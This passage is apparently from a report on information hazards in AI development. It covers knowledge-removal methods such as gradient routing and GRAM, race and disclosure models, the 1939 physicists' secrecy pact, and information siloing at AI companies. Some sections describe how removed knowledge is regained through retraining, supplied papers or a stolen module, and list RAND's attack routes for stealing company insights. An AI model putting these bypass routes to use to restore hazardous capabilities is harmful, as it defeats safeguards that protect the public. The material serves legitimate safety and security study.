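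The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024), which includes an experiment on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Training steered what the model learned from just 20 virology-related words into a small set of its artificial neurons, which were then deleted. The model got worse at predicting text about hazardous biology in general, even when the 20 words were excluded from the measurement.

Shilov and his colleagues refined this procedure during his fellowship at Anthropic. They reserve a small part of the network for the subject they want to remove, such as biology. When the model reads text labelled as biology, the training program calculates changes to every parameter as usual, but applies them only to the reserved part. For some of the text that is clearly not about biology, it switches off the reserved part so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. All remaining text,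 including any biology that the labels missed, trains the whole network normally. After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

Deleting the reserved part of the network also removes most of what the model learned from unlabelled biology text. Once that part has begun to specialise in biology, it responds most strongly to new biology text and so absorbs most of the learning from it, labelled or not. Shilov and colleagues measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model, leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read fewer than a million tokens of it, so less than 1% had leaked into the rest of the network.

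A more realistic test used a model of 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. After the removal, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to regain the biology of an ordinary model. A model that had unlearned biology after training needed only 50, and models trained on filtered text needed 325 or 350, depending on how strict the filter was. The method was therefore about as hard to undo as filtering. It also removed more biology for the same loss of other knowledge, but it increased the computing power needed to reach a given level of general ability by 5% or 6%.

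The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology text. Wikipedia's biology content in this experiment came to about 137 million tokens, so undoing the deletion took two thirds as much text as teaching the model biology in the first place. No method of this kind can do much better, because anyone who has the textbooks can teach the model again.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied the method to larger models and several subjects at once. They worked at the research company AE Studio with Anthropic, and called their version GRAM. It adds a separate module to the network for each sensitive subject. Their main model had 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Because each module can be on or off, one training run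 yields 16 versions of the model, while filtering would require training 16 models. A vetted biosecurity laboratory could have a version with virology while everyone else gets one without it.

In most tests, GRAM models with modules removed closely matched models trained on filtered text, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A simpler method, which trains a model on filtered text and then attaches a small add-on for each subject, did too. GRAM did better than the add-ons when several subjects were switched on together. It also beat both alternatives when half of the training text had no labels. In that case, the GRAM model with its modules removed was only as good at the sensitive subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both the filtered model and the one with add-ons.

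Even by the better of these figures, the models seem far from ignorant of the removed subjects. This is partly because the measure is how well a model predicts virology papers, and much of any virology paper is ordinary English. Roland and colleagues suspect that this matters most for small models, which would help explain why the gap widened as models grew. The larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, but they fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, which improved faster.

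The retraining test was also mild, because Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They did only one training run at each of the two largest model sizes, and they don't know how well the separation would survive the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot. As of July 2026, Anthropic had not applied the method to the models it sells.

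GRAM also lacks the main advantage of keeping knowledge out of a model entirely, which is that there is nothing to steal. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module had 49 million parameters. At the usual two bytes each, that makes a file of about 100 megabytes, small enough to email in a few pieces. If a developer publishes a model without its virology module and keeps the module for trusted customers, a thief who gets the module can put it back and have the full model. A developer who never intends to use the knowledge would do better to filter it out or permanently delete the module.

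### Ways around a model's ignorance

A model that has never read about a subject can still use a text about it supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions about hazardous biology together with the summary of a paper that contained the answer, the models did well. Circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented the models from using the supplied text in this way. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

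This weakness matters less when the text is easy to find, because a person who has found the right paper can read it without a model, but it matters more when the hard part is understanding the paper or combining twenty of them. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers can also use the weakness by connecting the model to a library of sensitive papers that only customers it has checked can use.

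A capable model may also work out what it was never taught. The forum post *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* raises this question about models that can keep learning, and none of these experiments answers it. O'Brien and colleagues' models could answer quiz questions but had no training in following instructions or carrying out long tasks. The other experiments mainly tested how well a model predicts text. A model that knows general chemistry and cell biology already has most of the knowledge that the removed subject builds on, and developers can't remove that knowledge without making the model useless to honest scientists. Filtering therefore probably protects best against the recall of specific facts, such as a particular mutation or a growth temperature, and worst against conclusions that follow from ordinary science.

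For this reason, hardly anyone proposes relying on ignorance alone. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI models can do, places ignorance in the first of three layers: developers can choose the training data, change what the model learns from it, and restrict the finished system's inputs and outputs.

### Research that nobody chose

Abstention assumes that someone decides what to study. Berg could postpone his experiment because he controlled it and knew roughly what it might produce before he began. Automated research weakens this assumption. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe "AI scientists", systems that generate hypotheses, plan experiments and carry out the whole process with very little supervision. They expect the cost of producing one more hypothesis to fall almost to zero. A company that tests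 ten thousand ideas overnight has not considered whether each was wise to pursue, and it already has the results before anyone reviews them.

An experiment from 2022 shows how close useful and hazardous results can be. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used software that designed possible drug molecules and penalized those likely to be toxic. For a conference on weapons risks, they changed the software to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted to be more poisonous than VX. The researchers made none of them. An ordinary search for safe drugs uses the same toxicity predictions to reject the worst candidates. If the company keeps a record of those rejected molecules, it may have a list of poisons without having looked for one.

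In biology and chemistry there is still a natural place to stop, because a predicted molecule has to be made and tested, which remains slow and expensive. Tomašev and colleagues argue that as ideas become easier to generate, physical testing will increasingly hold science back. This delay slows medicine, but it also gives people time to decide against making something dangerous. There is no such delay when the experiment itself runs on a computer, as it does for algorithmic insights and cyberattacks. A system that searches for better training methods or for flaws in software can generate an idea, test it and record a working result within hours.

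Developers could give such a system a model with the dangerous subject filtered out of its training data, so that it is less likely to reach that subject by accident. However, a system without knowledge of virology may also fail to recognise that one of its results is a dangerous virus. Rathi and Radford found that they could still train their filtered models to respond appropriately to medical questions, so a model might be able to recognise a forbidden subject without much knowledge of it.

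A company could also have a separate program check the results and delete anything hazardous before a person reads it. The program would occasionally delete a cure without anyone knowing. Someone would also have to tell it what a hazardous result looks like, which would require thinking in some detail about what the system might find.

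## Changing the incentives to race and to disclose

Some information is dangerous only because of what people gain by acting on it, so changing what they gain can remove the danger without hiding the information. For example, news that a rival laboratory is two months from finishing a powerful model doesn't help anyone build one, but a laboratory that hears it may skip its safety tests to finish first. If finishing second were nearly as rewarding as finishing first, the laboratory would run its tests even if the news were public.

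Incentives also affect the decision to publish. The first scientist to publish a discovery gets the credit, so one who withholds it to protect the public may lose the credit to a competitor.

### How much safety a racer gives up

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology such as powerful AI. The mathematics applies equally to two companies. The article is the published version of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

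Each competitor has a research capability, x, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a competitor down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both competitors equally. Each competitor values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much the competitor minds losing. At η = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

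The remaining variable is decisiveness, m, which sets how much a small lead in performance improves the odds:

chance of winning = e^(m × own performance) / [e^(m × own performance) + e^(m × rival's performance)]

When m is low, luck decides most races. With a lead of 0.1, a competitor wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 65% if m is 6, and 88% if m is 20.

Suppose that two competitors are equally capable and know it. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by md/4. Winning rather than losing is worth ηs to it, so the gain is mηsd/4. The cost is d/2, because half the time it would have won anyway and now runs a slightly higher risk of disaster. Neither competitor wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

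mηs/4 = 1/2, so s = 2/(mη)

If this comes to more than 1, both choose full safety.

With m = 6 and η = 0.9, both competitors in the model choose a safety level of about 0.37, and the race ends in disaster 63% of the time. If η falls to one third, so that second place is worth two thirds as much as first, both choose full safety and the risk falls to zero, even though their capabilities and their knowledge of each other have not changed. No amount of care would make a real technology perfectly safe, so the actual risk would not reach zero.

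Making second place more attractive is harder in practice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) suggests building trust, sharing technologies and merging rival projects. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the competitor who is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Most countries accepted a similar bargain, agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI company could also make losing less painful for a rival by licensing its best models to it at a low price, but the company would give up much of what it was racing for.

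### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published their model in a 2016 journal article. The model doesn't include luck, so the team with the best performance always wins. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability matters more to winning than skimping on safety does.

They compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for a race between two teams:

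| Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, public knowledge makes the race more dangerous than private knowledge. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1. If each knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of half that number. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75 and a 25% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, which would give it a performance of 1.1. The stronger team has to cut its own safety level to 0.4 to match that, and the risk rises to 60%.

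If the weaker team's capability had been 0.5, public knowledge of capabilities would have reduced the risk, because the stronger team would have seen that it could win with full safety. Under private knowledge, it would still have run a 25% risk. Publishing capabilities therefore leads teams to take less risk when their capabilities are far apart and more when they are close.

The second row of the table has half the enmity of the first. Even with all capabilities public, the risk there is 23%, lower than the 33% in the first row with secrecy. On these numbers, caring less about losing reduces the risk more than hiding one's progress does. In the third row, where both enmity and µ are low, public knowledge is safer than secrecy, as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out.

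Ignorance of all capabilities is safest in every row, but it is hard to arrange. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies that now test every new model against their rivals' models know far more about their own and their rivals' capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck and found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. With µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the order reverses at m = 6. They suggest that when luck matters more, even closely matched rivals who can see each other gain little by cutting corners, so they become careful faster than competitors who can't see their rivals. But even in a very decisive race, secrecy may not reduce the risk much. For the same µ and η, the formulas of Armstrong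 and colleagues, which describe the limit as m grows, give a risk of about 49% with or without secrecy.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an old one, as seems to be true of scaling up an existing model. They expect it to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, as seems to be true of inventing a new kind of model. A company that cites these results to justify hiding its progress should therefore say which case it thinks it is in.

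There are historical examples of both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected hundreds by 1959. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information would have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed Americans how close the Soviet satellite programme was, and they hurried their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose such cases to illustrate their model, so they don't test it.

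### One optimist among twenty-five

Changing what competitors gain from a race does not solve every problem of disclosure, because well-meaning people make mistakes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups in which everyone wants the common good and any member can act alone.

Suppose that 25 researchers independently discover the same dangerous method, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each of them weighs the matter carefully and has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all 25 get it right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 25 times, or

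0.95^25 ≈ 0.28.

So there is a 72% chance that at least one of them publishes, which is enough to release the information. The same effect occurs in auctions, where the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

If a researcher needed one other discoverer to agree before publishing, the chance of a wrong publication would fall to 36%. If publication needed a majority, 13 of the 25 would have to make the same mistake, and the chance would be less than one in ten billion. Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem, because if each researcher has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial publication, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

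These figures assume that the researchers' mistakes are independent. If they all rely on the same flawed risk assessment and have no other source of error, they are either all correct or all wrong. The chance of a wrong publication is then 5% under any rule, so voting does not reduce it.

Real groups are somewhere in between. Suppose a shared mistake has a 4% chance of convincing everyone, and otherwise each researcher has about a 1% chance of going wrong independently. Each still has a 5% chance of error overall. If each researcher acts alone, the group publishes wrongly 26% of the time. A majority vote cuts this to 4%, but no vote among these 25 people can do better.

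Incentives are a likely source of shared mistakes. If all 25 voters would become famous by publishing, they may all underestimate the danger, and a vote among them will not correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues note that majority voting reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. They also discuss letting other people vote, such as those the decision would affect. But each extra voter could leak the method.

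Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest ways to avoid the curse without talking to anyone. A discoverer can imagine how the others would vote and follow the majority, or she can demand stronger evidence when more people could act. In one of their examples, a lone discoverer should act on any positive estimate of the benefit, while each of four discoverers should wait until her estimate exceeds a typical error in such estimates. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that, among people who can act alone, the curse is a problem only for those who ignore it. That is right, but someone who has just made a secret discovery rarely knows how many others have made it.

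Another post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that history favours people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against leaking them. But people may remember the successes better than the failures. Ellsberg also revealed what a government was hiding from its own citizens, so his case is a poor guide to whether somebody should publish instructions for making a virus.

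### The physicists' pact of 1939

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs, from letters, telegrams and interviews, an attempt by nuclear physicists to change their colleagues' incentives to publish. In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, learned that a uranium atom splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, there would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, but Fermi answered "Nuts!"

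On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question. He said that physicists in New York might decide to stop publishing and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, the Paris team assumed that the New York physicists had dropped the idea, and in March it published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

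By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They had sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. When he heard about the French article, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number, which was how many neutrons each split nucleus released.

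At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that they could prove what they had found and when, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a Washington group that had been working on uranium promised their support. Niels Bohr agreed to the plan, although he doubted it would work.

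Joliot's team refused. They believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed for nuclear power research. They had also seen an American news report that seemed to credit the Washington group with their discovery. Szilard explained that the Washington group had found something different and harmless, but Joliot cabled back that he wanted to publish now.

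The French article appeared on 22 April, with an estimate that each split released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about two and a half, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany wrote to their government about it, a British physicist warned his government, and official research began in both countries.

Szilard kept pushing for secrecy, and in February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but the head of the Columbia group later persuaded him. German physicists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and gave up on it. They turned instead to a rare form of hydrogen and never got enough of it. Mark and Scher (2025),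 in *Governing AI R&D*, quote a historian's view that the German programme might have gone quite differently with the American result, though nobody can show that it would have produced a bomb.

In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would make a new element, later named plutonium, which could also sustain a chain reaction. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described, not realizing that it was relevant to fission.

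The protests over that article helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council. He wrote to journal editors to propose that they send him fission papers before printing them. His group would approve the harmless ones for publication and circulate the others privately. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks, nearly all American fission research had stopped appearing in print, without a government order.

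Breit's plan closely resembled the one that had failed 14 months earlier, but Breit had an official position, while Szilard had neither a job nor a home. Breit also went through the editors, whose journals printed nearly all the important work. Most importantly, France was falling, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months before. Both plans tried to protect the authors' credit, and Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists extra, because staying unknown would hurt them most. Protecting credit hadn't been enough to persuade Joliot, who also needed to believe that the others would keep quiet.

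AI researchers would find such an agreement harder to reach, partly because they can post a paper online without asking an editor. The physicists were also keeping secrets from a common enemy. AI companies compete for the same customers, and they would have to hold back for fear of what they themselves might build.

### What AI developers could agree on

Rivals can most easily agree to share information that protects everyone and gives little advantage to anyone. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls these "areas of mutual interest" and gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. A crash makes passengers afraid of flying, whoever built the plane. The paper suggests that AI companies could share some methods for evaluating risks, standards for managing them, and the thresholds at which a model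 becomes too dangerous to release without further protection.

Some of this is easy to share. A company can announce that it won't release a model that can break into a bank's computers unaided, and rivals learn nothing about how to build such a model. If the company also publishes its test for that ability, rivals can use it to measure their progress towards it. A description of a failed safeguard may help other companies repair theirs, but it can also help attackers. Companies could share these details privately under an agreed rule about who sees them.

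Pooling also reduces a risk that the simplest race model leaves out. That model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a company that is behind can have an accident too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both competitors' precautions count, the race became more dangerous, because extra care still slows a competitor down just as much but does less to make its own victory safe. If both competitors' precautions count equally, η is 0.9 and neither competitor knows its capability, the chosen safety level falls to 55% of what it would otherwise have been, unless it was already at the maximum. Sharing a repair for a known fault makes both competitors safer without slowing either much.

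Common standards go further because they can remove the advantage of being careless. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the leading companies agree not to train models beyond a set level until they could monitor them well enough. They would measure the level by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), OpenAI published a score of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. Ordinary perplexity can't fall below 1, so these figures must use another scale. The companies would need to agree on a scale and a test text before they could agree on a limit.

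Pachocki concedes that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could keep to the limit and still get ahead. He didn't propose a first limit. The companies would also have to trust one another's numbers or let an outsider check them.

### Where voluntary pacing stands

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). At least 1,171 people signed it, including Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research, in case that became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together.

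John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Joliot lacked this kind of knowledge in 1939. Many physicists had agreed to Szilard's plan, but as far as Joliot knew, hardly anyone had.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

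The leading AI companies gave up little by agreeing in public. Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that these companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. The obstacles they listed were competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump, whose administration doesn't want to lose its lead over China.

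At the end of September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. On 30 November Amodei published a second part of his essay, calling for Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training runs and releases. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. In early December, eleven weeks after the first part of Amodei's essay, Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement.

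Anthropic has also slowed down on its own. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved dozens of engineers from improving models to making them safer. Smaller experiments continue and will make up for some of the delay. This is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than an essay, because Anthropic gives something up by delaying, but it doesn't show that competitors would do the same. Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, so it now has many more investors who may object if a rival overtakes it.

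### Cheating, antitrust and advertising the prize

Promises alone are weak because a competitor can gain by secretly breaking an agreement that benefits both sides. In the race model, if the two equal competitors from the earlier example (m = 6, η = 0.9) agree on full safety, each can expect a payoff of 0.55, compared with 0.20 without the agreement. If one of them secretly cuts its safety to 0.8, its expected payoff rises to 0.64, while the other's falls to 0.29.

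A competitor will keep its promise if its rival is likely to discover cheating and respond, or if it has less to gain by winning. Governments could check compliance under a treaty, and companies can also make cheating more likely to be discovered by letting in outsiders. In this example, neither competitor gains by cheating when η is one third, which is a reason to raise the value of second place even after everyone has signed.

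Relying on law instead of companies' promises draws a different objection. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that asked for them. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that big companies can afford and small ones can't. According to Axios, safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly those that anyone can download and alter. A law that applied only to the most expensive training runs would answer much of Sacks's objection but do little about small models.

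Competition law is a more immediate obstacle to a private pact. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint delay of new models might count as such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence, since in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court rejected this as a reason to restrict competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

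The comparison with a safety pact is imperfect because those carmakers had agreed to be less careful than they could have been. Exchanging safety findings is also legally safer than agreeing on release dates, and a company can pause on its own, as Anthropic did. American law generally allows competitors to lobby the government together for a rule that binds them all, which is one practical reason to ask Congress for a law, apart from the problem of cheating.

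Finally, an agreement to hold back can draw attention to the research, just as Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression can. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing articles on fission. The physicists' silence protected their results, but it led him to conclude that the Americans were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

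An agreement to slow AI in general would reveal little of this kind, since the companies already tell investors how valuable their models will be. A more precise agreement could reveal more. When OpenAI published its scores, it said that models scoring below 0.8 had made major gains in cybersecurity and mathematics. A company outside the agreement could also learn from any limit near that figure how far it had to go.

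## Siloing information inside an AI company

Siloing means dividing information among groups so that people learn only what their work requires. Security specialists call this compartmentalization, and each division is a compartment. Under the need-to-know rule, people of any rank get access to a compartment only if their task requires it.

Suppose the company that found a cheaper way to arrange its training text wants to silo the method. Managers label the project secret, and its leader lists the six people who may know about it. Engineers move the code and notes to a folder that only those six can open. Software records who opens the folder and alerts the security team if a file leaves it. When one of the six changes teams or resigns, an administrator removes their access the same day.

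The company has to monitor what leaves the folder because an access list can't stop the people on it from taking files. The Indian Express reported that in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer charged with stealing confidential information about Google's AI technology. According to the original charges, described in CBS News' *U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google* (2024), he began moving files to a personal account in May 2022 and took more than 500. Google first noticed in December 2023.

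Former employees also still remember what they learned after their accounts are closed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise that something they know is a secret.

### Conjecture's policy of 2022

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, published its siloing rules in July 2022. The rules covered only information about how to make AI systems more capable, which its researchers expected some of their safety work to reveal.

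Every project at Conjecture was secret, private or public. A secret project had an exact list of people who could know about it. A private one was open to a looser group, such as the whole company or another safety organisation. Staff could discuss a public project with anyone, though they still had to use discretion. Conjecture preferred to label whole projects rather than single ideas, because people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. The drawback was that some harmless information became secret too.

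Each secret or private project had an access document, which listed who knew about it and which facts they could share more widely. Anyone on a secret project could propose adding a person, but the project leader had to discuss it first and every other member could object. Disputes went to an "infohazard coordinator", who was also the chief executive and knew every secret in the company. Staff could ask him to make a new project secret, and he needed a good reason to refuse. Loosening a restriction was harder, since every member of the project had to agree, and trusted outsiders also had to approve publication.

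The company tried to hide even the number of secret projects from people who didn't need to know it. A colleague who hears that three secret projects began in one month can guess that somebody has found something. Staff could admit that they had secret work, but could say no more than that. If an outsider asked directly, they were to say that a policy prevented them from answering.

Conjecture advised members of a secret project to talk rather than write where possible, because messages leave copies, and warned them that Google Docs keeps deleted text in a document's history. It also told them not to share the secret with their romantic partners, since everyone on the project would then have to trust everyone else's partner. The company would dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, even senior leaders, but promised to be lenient about honest mistakes.

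Readers who commented on Conjecture's policy worried most about the coordinator. One warned that someone with so much power over a project but so little contact with it tends to slow it down, and suggested that he answer some requests within three hours. The same reader thought a chief executive who alone knew every secret would have nobody to discuss strategy with, so a second person should know them all too. That would help, but it would also double the number of people who could leak every secret. Another reader pointed out that the more people knew a secret, the harder it became to relax the restrictions on it, because each of them had a veto. This makes restrictions hardest to relax on widely known secrets, which usually have the least left to protect.

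Conjecture designed these rules to prevent accidental leaks rather than espionage, and planned to review them every quarter. One reader asked for a report on how the rules had worked after six months, but added that such a report might itself leak something. The policy describes in unusual detail how a small company planned to keep its secrets, but Conjecture published it at the start of a trial, so it can't show how well the plan worked.

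### How much a shorter list helps

Conjecture justified its lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is only 21%. Even if each person is 99% reliable, the chance is 74%.

A similar calculation shows what a company gains by telling fewer people. Suppose that 200 people know a secret and that each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year. These numbers are invented. The chance of at least one leak within the year is

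1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%.

If only 20 people know, the chance falls to about 10%.

Now suppose the company splits the secret into two parts that are useless separately, and tells ten people each part. Each part has a 4.9% chance of leaking within the year. If leaks happen independently, the chance that both parts leak is

0.049 × 0.049 ≈ 0.24%,

which is about 40 times lower than for the undivided secret. The chance that somebody leaks something is still about 10%, but one leak no longer gives away the whole secret.

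In practice the benefit would be smaller, because somebody usually has to know both parts to make them work together. One such coordinator, with the same 0.5% chance of leaking, raises the yearly risk from 0.24% to about 0.74%, adding twice as much risk as the other 20 people together. The risk also grows quickly with time, because a part that leaks one year stays leaked in later years. Even without a coordinator, the chance that both parts leak within five years is about 4.9%, or 20 times the one-year figure.

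The most doubtful assumption is that the two groups' leaks are independent. If both groups keep their files on the same server, one break-in exposes everything. If such a break-in has a 2% yearly chance, on top of the individual leaks, the risk is about 11% for the undivided secret and 2.2% for the divided one. Splitting the secret then cuts the risk to a fifth, compared with a fortieth if the leaks were independent.

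People may also leak for the same reason, as a rival might hire half the team or an unpopular decision might anger everyone at once. A thief who has one part also knows what to look for next. When leaks tend to happen together, the chance of losing both parts is higher than 0.24%. The chance that at least one of the 200 people leaks in a given year is lower than 63%, because the leaks would cluster in a few years and leave more years with none.

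Some secrets can't be usefully split between employees. A method for ordering training text, for example, might fit in one sentence, and half of that sentence would be a strong hint at the rest. The company can then only limit how many people know the secret.

### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked out what a company would need to do to protect its insights from attackers of different strengths. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a meeting in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. They also interviewed eight experts individually.

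The result includes a catalogue of 44 attack routes in nine categories. Attackers can run their own code on a company's computers, steal passwords, and break or bypass the system that controls access. They can exploit weaknesses specific to AI systems, bribe or blackmail people, and intercept data or conversations. They can also get into the building or tamper with something the company buys.

Thirty-eight of these routes come from an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six for insights: former employees, poisoned training data, innocent-sounding questions that draw out a secret, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Most of the additions would be little help in stealing weights, which are too large to be overheard or read off a screen.

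The experts judged which attackers could use each route. They thought even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, staff who fall for a trick, and tampered software. These attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill, so a company that neglects basic security will gain little from elaborate siloing.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then described five insight security levels. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and is meant to stop a stronger attacker.

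| Level | Strongest attacker it should usually stop | How the company divides information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | It doesn't; any employee can open any team's research |
| 2 | A skilled hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with lists of members, which software enforces |
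| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and help from a state | A separate set of encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, $1 billion and help from a state | Separate buildings, and no shared staff between the most sensitive compartments |

They leave companies to decide which level each insight should have. They also claim less for level 5 than for the other levels, saying only that it "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such attacks.

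Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how the levels would work by following one request through all of them. A team at an imaginary company has a training recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different data so she can decide which training data to collect next.

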